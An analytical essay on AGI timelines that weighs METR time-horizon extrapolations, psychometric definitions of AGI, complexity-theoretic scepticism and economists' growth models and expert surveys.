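Another possibility is that the fields agree about the next few years and disagree about what comes later. The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament gives some reason to think that groups can diverge on long-run questions. According to Asterisk Magazine, the median superforecaster initially gave a 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25%. This question was also about economic effects, and the comparison was with superforecasters, not economists.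 But a fivefold difference is larger than almost any in the panel's first three waves, and questions about drug sales or ride-hailing in 2030 might never have revealed it.

Direct evidence that experts within a field disagree about timelines is stronger than direct evidence that different fields agree. The AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey gave dates spanning most of the range that different fields could cover, so even if economists had a later median date for AGI, many AI researchers would still expect it that late or later.

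None of this can be extended to psychologists. The panel has no category for them, so if any took part, the institute counted them under another heading. The AI Impacts survey covers people who publish at AI venues. Some psychologists have argued in public that today's AI lacks essential parts of human intelligence, but there are no comparable data on when psychologists as a group expect AGI. Inferring their forecasts from the best-known critics would repeat the mistake of reading Cunningham's chart as a survey of economists.

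## What AI researchers and psychologists each know about machine capability

AI researchers can measure how fast systems improve. Psychologists and cognitive scientists have spent a century working out what test scores mean and how human abilities depend on one another. Forecasters need both kinds of knowledge, because they can use rising scores to estimate a date for AGI only if the test measures the abilities that AGI requires.

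### Turning a trend into a date

Forecasters who extrapolate AI progress often start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

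p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = H the chance is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every 16-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

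If the horizon doubles every d months, the wait until it grows from H₀ to a required H₁ is

d × log₂(H₁/H₀) months.

In spring 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Suppose a forecaster starts from 16 hours and sets the milestone at AI completing tasks that take a person a full work-year, about 2,000 hours. The horizon must then grow 125-fold, or about 7 doublings. At 4 months per doubling, that takes 28 months, until the summer of 2028. At 7 months, it takes 49 months, until the spring of 2030. Requiring tasks that take three work-years adds 1.6 doublings, or another 6 months at the faster pace and 11 at the slower.

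The forecaster may also want a success rate above 50%. A model reached an 80% horizon of about 3 hours that same spring, and starting from that horizon adds 2.4 doublings. The table starts from April 2026.

| Required horizon | Doublings | 3 months each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year, 50% success | 7.0 | Early 2028 | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Three work-years, 50% success | 8.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
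| One work-year, 80% success | 9.4 | Summer 2028 | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| Three work-years, 80% success | 11.0 | Early 2029 | End of 2029 | Autumn 2032 |

These dates range from early 2028 to autumn 2032, even though they all come from the same measurements and assume steady exponential growth. The doubling time makes the most difference. It was about seven months from 2019 to early 2025, although *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* noted that growth might have accelerated since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the AI Futures Project's update that spring put it at 4 to 4.5 months. As a rough check, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes in spring 2025, and getting from there to 16 hours in a year takes a doubling every 3.8 months. Forecasters can use the long record, which may be out of date, or the recent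 one, which rests on few models.

Reliability could matter even more than the table suggests. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3 hours, the curve above implies a 99% horizon of just under 4 minutes. That is 8 doublings below the 50% horizon, which would add 32 months at the faster pace and 56 at the slower. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones, so these figures are only an indication of how much the required success rate matters.

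The doubling time could also change. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. If each takes 10% longer, they take 38. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research, which would shorten the doublings. In the data up to March 2025, METR found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that keeps accelerating. It has seen no slowdown since. The trend can't show where it will end because, as METR points out, fitting an S-shaped curve to data with no slowdown gives wildly different ceilings for tiny differences in the data.

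### How far the measurements reach

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the worked example starts at the limit of reliable measurement. When METR enlarged the suite in January, it reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more. No task in the suite is close to 2,000 hours long, and timing a person on such a task would take a year.

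An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on a forecast. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), uncertainty about how long tasks take people probably inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. Correcting for it might lower them by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. A 60% cut would reduce the horizon from 16 hours to 6.4, a difference of 1.3 doublings, or about 5 months at the faster pace. The effect on the trend is more worrying, because the inflation is worst for models near the edge of the task suite and so would make recent progress look faster than it was.

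Another objection, from *How to game the METR plot*, is that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell. The topics of those tasks are public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the six years before and on similar trends in other datasets. That seems right about the general direction, but it helps less with estimating the doubling time since 2024, which differs between the columns of the table.

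The trend is also mostly about software. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the gap has not changed since METR measured it and models improve at the same pace in both areas, visual computer use would reach any given horizon 21 to 47 months after software.

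This matters for definitions like the expert panel's, under which AGI isn't reached until even the hardest occupation to automate can be automated. Assuming tasks of three work-years, a 99% success rate, the hundredfold lag and a doubling time of 7 months, the calculation gives 2039. Someone can therefore accept METR's measurements, assume the exponential trend continues, and still defend almost any date from 2028 to the end of the 2030s.

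### Whether scaling is enough

Extrapolation assumes that whatever has driven progress will keep driving it, and many AI researchers doubt this. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 researchers. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 76% thought adding computing power and data to current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that about 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, so the survey can't show much about what the people who train the largest models think.

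The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the panel had in mind: trouble with long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously, no episodic memory (memory of particular events), and gaps in causal reasoning.

The survey question behind the 76% didn't mention a date, although news outlets often treat the result as evidence for long timelines. Two researchers could both give scaling a 20% chance of being enough for AGI, and both think that if it is, AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030. If scaling isn't enough, one might see a 30% chance that somebody will find the missing ideas by 2030, and the other a 3% chance. Their overall probabilities of AGI by 2030 would be 38% and 16%, although they would have given the same answer in the survey.

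Prominent researchers have since moved further apart. Demis Hassabis shortened his timeline during 2026, although his company's scale for AGI is fairly demanding. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the scale's second level, "competent AGI", requires a system to match the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and self-evaluation, and that the company's 2025 update put current systems one level below that. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026 (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*).

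LeCun's main argument is that intelligence requires a model of how the world works. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, translates arguments like this into the terms of theoretical computer science. A large enough neural network could in principle represent a model of the world, so on Guerzhoy's reading the question is whether a network can learn one from text alone. Translated this way, surprisingly many sceptical arguments are claims about what systems can learn from a feasible amount of data. Such claims can be tested against evidence, and they could stop applying when developers change the data or the training method.

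Planning is now the least accurate entry on the panel's list of weaknesses, because a model that completes software tasks that would take a professional two days has to plan to some extent. The results since 2025 are much weaker evidence about continuous learning and episodic memory, because METR's tasks are self-contained and an agent starts each one from scratch.

### What building AI doesn't teach

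Laboratory experience gives people little practice at long-range forecasting. An engineer finds out within weeks or months whether a new training method works, but a forecast for 2040 takes years to check. Answers to the AI Impacts survey also changed with the format of the question, which suggests that many AI researchers had no settled forecast to report. Seeing unreleased models is an advantage, but mainly for forecasting the next year or two.

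Building AI also teaches little about how people work elsewhere. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, so that a program can score the result. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole. METR also measures the length of tasks by timing professionals who know as little about the project as a new hire would. An employee who already knew the project would be faster, so an 8-hour horizon corresponds to less than 8 hours of that employee's work.

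A result from OpenAI suggests that even paid software work behaves differently from METR's tasks. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Price should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer would need, so success should have fallen as prices rose, and METR doesn't explain why it didn't. AI researchers could easily miss such differences because they spend much of their time programming and running experiments, which are among the things AI does best. They may see more automation in their own jobs than almost anyone else would.

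### Whether human tests work on machines

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists can't take this for granted even with people. Repeating a list of digits backwards is a trivial skill, but it is a useful test for people. Their attention is limited, and those who do well at it also tend to do well on very different reasoning problems. A simple computer program that can reverse a list of any length and do nothing else would get a perfect score, but we couldn't infer anything about its reasoning from that score.

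Language models are much more capable than that program, but the same problem arises. A model may have been trained on questions much like those in the test, or it may reach the right answers by a method that fails when the wording changes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines competing definitions of AGI, treats several basic questions as open: whether an adapted test item measures the same property in a machine as in a person, whether scores mean the same thing for differently built systems, and whether those systems' memory, tools and prompts are comparable. Decades of validating the tests on people can't answer these questions.

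A model's test score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve without training. Earlier in 2026, the best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on it (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on another harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

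Whether Astra reasons about new situations as well as people do depends partly on whether the software used with the model counts as part of the system. A forecaster predicting what AI will be able to do should probably count it, if it also works on problems its designers did not anticipate. A psychologist who wants to know what the model itself has learned would prefer the lower figure, which excludes the software.

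### A psychometric score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to define AGI with human tests. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. To specify these abilities, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical analysis of ability tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests for ten broad abilities and made each ability worth 10 points out of 100.

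| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and its release of GPT-5 in August 2025. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029. However, 23 of those points are for speed and the two kinds of long-term memory, where GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4, so extrapolating each ability separately gives no date for those three.

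Neither calculation is a good forecast, since two models are too few for a trend and a missing ability can appear suddenly. But they show how much the date depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because they allow this. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on storing memories would still get 9 points for speed, though it is hard to call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, warn that the total could mislead, and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

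*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition also leaves open whether a model that needs careful prompting has passed. The definition covers less than most timelines do, because Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills and specialised know-how. They also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. A system could score 100% and still not meet the expert panel's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming most professionals in their own occupations.

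The published scores stop at GPT-5, so they don't cover the 2026 models. The paper treats the original ARC-AGI challenge as an example of on-the-spot reasoning, so the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that these newer models would score higher on that ability. There is no similar evidence that they have learned to store new memories.

### Cultural technologies and learning from little data

Some psychologists, including Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, object to comparing AI models with human minds at all. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models are better understood as a new way for people to use what others have already learned, and compares them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. On this view, a model is more like a library than like a child exploring the world.

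If large models only reorganise what people have written, they should do well where people have written a lot and badly in situations nobody has described. The first ARC-AGI-3 scores fitted that expectation very well, but Astra's result a few months later does not. The account could still describe the models' role in society, since a technology that passes on human knowledge may also solve new problems. But it can't support a long timeline unless it also identifies something such a technology will not be able to do.

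Learning from little data is a better candidate. Children can learn a new concept from a few examples and use it elsewhere. *Human Insights for Machine Smarts*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives the example of a child who has learned to skip and can work out how to skip backwards. Current language models train on far more text than any child could hear. Brenden Lake of New York University is among the researchers trying to build models that learn the way children do.

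This inefficiency delays AGI only where data are scarce. It matters little for code and mathematics, because data on both are plentiful and a program can check the answers. There is less data on how a particular company works, why its last project failed, or what a new experiment means. METR's distinction between a new hire and an experienced employee concerns the same ability, because the experienced employee is faster thanks to what they learned in a few months at one workplace. If models remain poor at learning this way, they could keep improving on self-contained tasks without being able to replace most employees. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to work out unfamiliar rules, so Astra's result is some evidence of progress, though learning the rules of a small environment is much easier than learning a job.

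### The claim that human-level AI is intractable

The most extreme position among cognitive scientists is that nobody will build human-level AI for decades, because it is mathematically infeasible. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present this as a theorem. They imagine an engineer with perfect data about human behaviour, in the form of pairs that each join a situation to something a person might do in it. The engineer can draw as many pairs as they like from a distribution D and use any learning method, present or future. The task is to find a program A, within some size limit, that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

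Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B_s is the set of things people might do in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, n is the size of the situation's description, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as n grows. The engineer only has to succeed with non-negligible probability.

The proof relies on another problem, which computer scientists already believe to be intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow far too quickly as its size increases. In that problem, one is given samples of inputs and outputs and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does meaningfully better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If the engineer had a fast learning method, one could run it on these samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If that program beat chance,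 a perfect program would have to exist. A fast learning method would therefore solve this problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist. They call current systems "decoys" and consider human-like AI within the next few decades astronomically unlikely.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that D changes its meaning halfway through. At the start it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured (human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess), so a method could learn it without being able to learn everything. The proof shows only that no fast method learns everything, which computer scientists had known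 since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard dataset, though neural networks learned to do this years ago. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark images from light ones. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-level AI is feasible. Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and a way to account for how some learning methods happen to suit some problems, and neither exists at present.

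Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about AGI. Even if someone repaired the theorem, it would have limited relevance to most timelines, because it concerns reproducing human behaviour rather than getting things done. A system could write better software than any person while behaving nothing like one. Van Rooij and colleagues predict that careful testing will always reveal differences between AI and people. They may well be right, but such differences would hardly affect a forecast of when AI can do people's jobs.

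In the 2026 paper *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeated their claim that even astronomical resources would not bring AI systems close to human cognition, according to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*. They are nearly as critical of their own field. The paper's abstract describes psychology as having weak theoretical foundations and neglecting computational skills. They do not represent psychologists in general. In the same journal issue, Judith Fan of Stanford presents generative AI as a powerful tool for studying human creativity (Association for Psychological Science, *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?*).

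### Missing abilities and the speed of engineering

Cognitive scientists are most useful when they name an ability that people have and machines lack, but this doesn't tell a forecaster how long engineers will need to supply it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might come from an added module that keeps adjusting a model's weights as it gains experience. They don't estimate how long the module would take to build, and the theory of human abilities wouldn't help them do so. Their only claim about timing is that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year of October 2025.

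Engineers may also find a way around a missing ability. Models make up for poor long-term memory by processing very large amounts of text at once, or by searching documents for what they need. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give a false impression of generality. But a workaround that is good enough for most jobs could bring transformative AI much sooner than faithfully replicating human memory would. Judging whether it is good enough requires knowledge of engineering costs and the jobs themselves, as well as memory.

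On this point the two kinds of expertise lead to different predictions about the near future. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that keeping text in view will not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The 16-hour time horizon of spring 2026 is already two working days. At 4 months per doubling, it would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in early 2027, after 2.3 more doublings. If memory is as serious a bottleneck as Hendrycks and colleagues think, growth should slow at about that point unless engineers solve the problem first. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 leaves little room for such a slowdown, and METR's current tasks are too short to detect one reliably.

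## What economists know about the step from capability to effect

After engineers build a capable system, companies still have to buy it, reorganise work around it and wait for the results, so the economic effects come later. This delay doesn't matter for high-level machine intelligence, which is defined without regard to adoption, but it does for Ord's transformative AI, which requires scientific and technological progress to double its pace. Most of the evidence below concerns economic effects. It is relevant to AI timelines when a milestone is defined by its effects, or when the same obstacles could slow AI research itself.

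### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 how much AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years. When a task becomes cheaper, the economy saves roughly the task's share of all costs multiplied by the fall in its cost. Acemoglu estimated that companies could profitably automate about 4.6% of tasks within the decade, and that they would save about 14.4% on each. So

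0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, which would be almost invisible in growth statistics.

The 4.6% comes from multiplying two estimates, the share of work that AI could affect (about a fifth) and the share of that work where using it would be profitable (a little under a quarter). The estimate of the cost saving came from experiments with AI systems from 2023 or earlier, on tasks such as writing and customer support.

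Later systems have overtaken the estimates of what AI can do and how much it saves. By spring 2026 the best models could complete some software tasks that take a professional two days. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which 26% of Americans who use AI at work said it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less. Acemoglu's 14.4% now looks low for tasks that suit AI, like those in the survey, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the survey relies on self-reports of time saved and his figure is a saving on a task's whole cost.

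It is harder to judge how much of this is profitable for companies. 赵, in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, reports a talk that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, gave at Harvard in September 2026. American unemployment was then only 4.1%, and total factor productivity had not risen noticeably. McCrory attributes this to the expensive reorganisation that companies must do first, for instance to give models access to scattered internal data. He still thinks current models, used as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel had earlier questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points. The highest of these estimates is about 25 times the lowest, though none assumes AGI.

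Acemoglu's formula takes AI's abilities as given, so it can't date them. Someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 could accept the method and enter larger numbers. Anthropic's own economic model, which also divides jobs into tasks, shows how much the inputs matter. In its "modest" scenario, people use AI for 4% of tasks by 2030, close to Acemoglu's share, and GDP is 1.6% larger than it would be without AI (Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026)). In the "substantial" scenario AI can do half of all knowledge work and GDP is 8.3% larger. In the "extreme" one, where AI improves itself and businesses adopt it very quickly, GDP is 32.4% larger, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*

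### Bottlenecks

Cheaper tasks help less when other tasks hold up the work. Suppose a job takes ten hours, five for analysis and five for meetings, and the meetings can't start until the analysis is finished. If AI does the analysis ten times faster, the job takes 5.5 hours, so the whole runs 1.8 times faster. If the analysis took no time at all, the meetings would still take five hours, so the job can never run more than twice as fast. In general, if AI makes a share a of a sequential job k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

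1 / ((1 − a) + a/k).

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

This arithmetic also applies to AI research, where economists' work on bottlenecks bears most directly on timelines. If research were a sequential job, AI could have produced the rough doubling that METR found at Anthropic by making half the work instantaneous, or by making 56% of it ten times faster. In the first case, progress would get no faster until AI also sped up some of the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 require such bottlenecks to ease quickly. They might, because researchers can redesign their work to avoid a slow step, which the formula doesn't account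 for.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same idea to the whole economy. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write total output as

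Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1.

Here Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the total stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. With two tasks and σ = ½, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If both outputs start at 1, raising one of them tenfold multiplies the total by about 1.8, as in the ten-hour job.

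Jones and Tonetti used the model to account for past American growth. Their main finding is that automation helps by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. The estimate is shaky because they asked a ChatGPT research tool which tasks had been automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

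They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. A few weeks before that draft, Coey (2026) quoted a growth explosion detectable only after 2100 in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. The draft includes a warning that its numbers may change. The mechanism seems more reliable than any of these dates.

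### When the limit disappears

The table's last row has no upper limit, and that is the basis of the argument for explosive growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have made this argument, and so have Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Normally, extra machines add less and less to output because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, this constraint would disappear. Output would be proportional to the stock of machines K, so that Y = AK, and the economy would grow at a rate of

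g = sA − δ,

where s is the share of output invested, A is what a dollar of machines produces in a year, and δ is the share of machines that wears out. Suppose that s is 25% and δ is 5%. If a dollar of machines produces 33 cents a year, growth is only 3.3%, but if it produces a dollar, growth is 20%. Full automation therefore isn't enough for very fast growth unless machines are also productive for their cost. Automating research could make them so, because AI researchers would keep raising A, and growth would itself accelerate.

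Erdil and Besiroglu are less certain of explosive growth than their reputation suggests. Even if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour, they give it only about a 50% chance by 2100, because regulation, physical limits or difficulties in controlling AI might prevent it. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises another doubt about the research step. It points out that the number of human researchers has already risen enormously, and argues that new ideas will still face barriers to implementation.

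The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once machines take over the last weak links. They disagree about whether any essential task will still need people during the forecast period. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, on the view that automation will come sooner.

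Part of that assumption is about whether and when AI will be able to do the last few tasks. The rest is about people, since a task also stays human if customers want a person to do it or the law requires one. Economists can be optimistic about the first part and doubtful about the second. Moll and Imas (2026), for example, say in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that such growth would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and people to keep spending heavily on what machines make instead of on scarce goods and human company. It would also require firms to find buyers for the extra output, AI to automate research, and AI-driven cyberattacks not to destroy much of the gain.

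Moll and Imas suggest annual growth of 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Even this is a big claim, since growth of 4.7% a year doubles an economy in 15 years. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large over the same period.

### What economists and AI experts forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is the best attempt so far to separate views about AI from views about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average. They made an overall forecast of economic growth, then one for each of three scenarios describing what AI can do by 2030.

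In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can handle almost any freelance programming job that would take a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but it doesn't have to be in use yet. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%.

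The table gives median forecasts of annual American growth. The ranges run from each group's median 10th percentile to its median 90th.

| Group | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 | Range, rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
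| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The later forecasts are more informative because the rapid scenario only has to be reached by the end of 2030, so most of 2025–29 comes before AI has those abilities. By 2045 AI would have had them for about 15 years, and the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5%. Economists' reasons included the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, ageing populations, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*).

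The researchers also split the variance of the forecasts, using the law of total variance in several steps. They compared the rapid scenario with the other two combined. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29, the shares were:

- 78.7% from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario. This would remain even if everyone knew which scenario had come true and agreed about its effects.
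- 16.1% from economists disagreeing about growth within the same scenario.
- 5.2% from the difference between the pooled forecasts for the rapid scenario and for the other two. This would disappear if everyone knew whether the rapid scenario would happen.

The appendix has an invented example in which the scenario matters far more. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Both are fairly sure of their growth estimates within each scenario. Differences between scenarios account for 89% of the variance, each forecaster's own uncertainty within a scenario for 7.8%, and disagreement between the forecasters within a scenario for 3.1%.

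The researchers conclude that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI will do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. Among economists and AI experts together, disagreement about economic outcomes within a given scenario accounted for 15.5% of the variance in the 2025–29 forecasts, while disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounted for only 0.4%. Cunningham had used published estimates to reach the opposite conclusion.

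But the small share of variance between scenarios doesn't show that AI's abilities matter little for growth. If a group gives the rapid scenario a probability p and expects it to change growth by d points, the variance between scenarios is p(1 − p)d². The economists' answers correspond to a p of 14% and a d of about 1, which gives 0.12, compared with a total variance of 2.2. Someone who gave the scenario even odds and expected it to add 8 points would get 16. The 5.2% therefore depends on the economists already expecting modest effects. The researchers also capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions, which hides some of the most extreme forecasts.

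The sample is also small and selective, since the researchers contacted 4,866 experts and kept 121. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version in February and March 2026, and its economists also expected little extra growth from the rapid scenario, with a median of 3.0% for 2025–29. Its computer scientists expected 5.0%. The gap was smaller for 2045–49, when the economists expected 4.0% and the computer scientists 5.5%. These answers are some evidence that the two fields differ about the effects of the same AI, although the panel's earlier answers had shown little difference between fields.

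### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Sacher and colleagues' survey seems to point the other way. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults, while Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff (NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*). The research is Anthropic's own, and the company gains from high expectations of AI because it sells AI systems. Two of the survey's five authors, Jones and Korinek, are economists on opposite sides of the argument about explosive growth.

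Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do today but disagreed about the next few years. About a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their current work by then, while American workers said 28% of theirs.

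Jobs explain some of this second difference, since much of Anthropic's work is programming and research. But Americans in computing, engineering and science said only 33%, or 40% if they used AI regularly. Anthropic's staff have also seen more of what AI can do, and people who expect less from it are probably less likely to join the company.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's researchers take this as a sign that the groups share a theory of the labour market but differ about AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two groups can agree that more automation means more unemployment and still disagree about how much it would add to growth.

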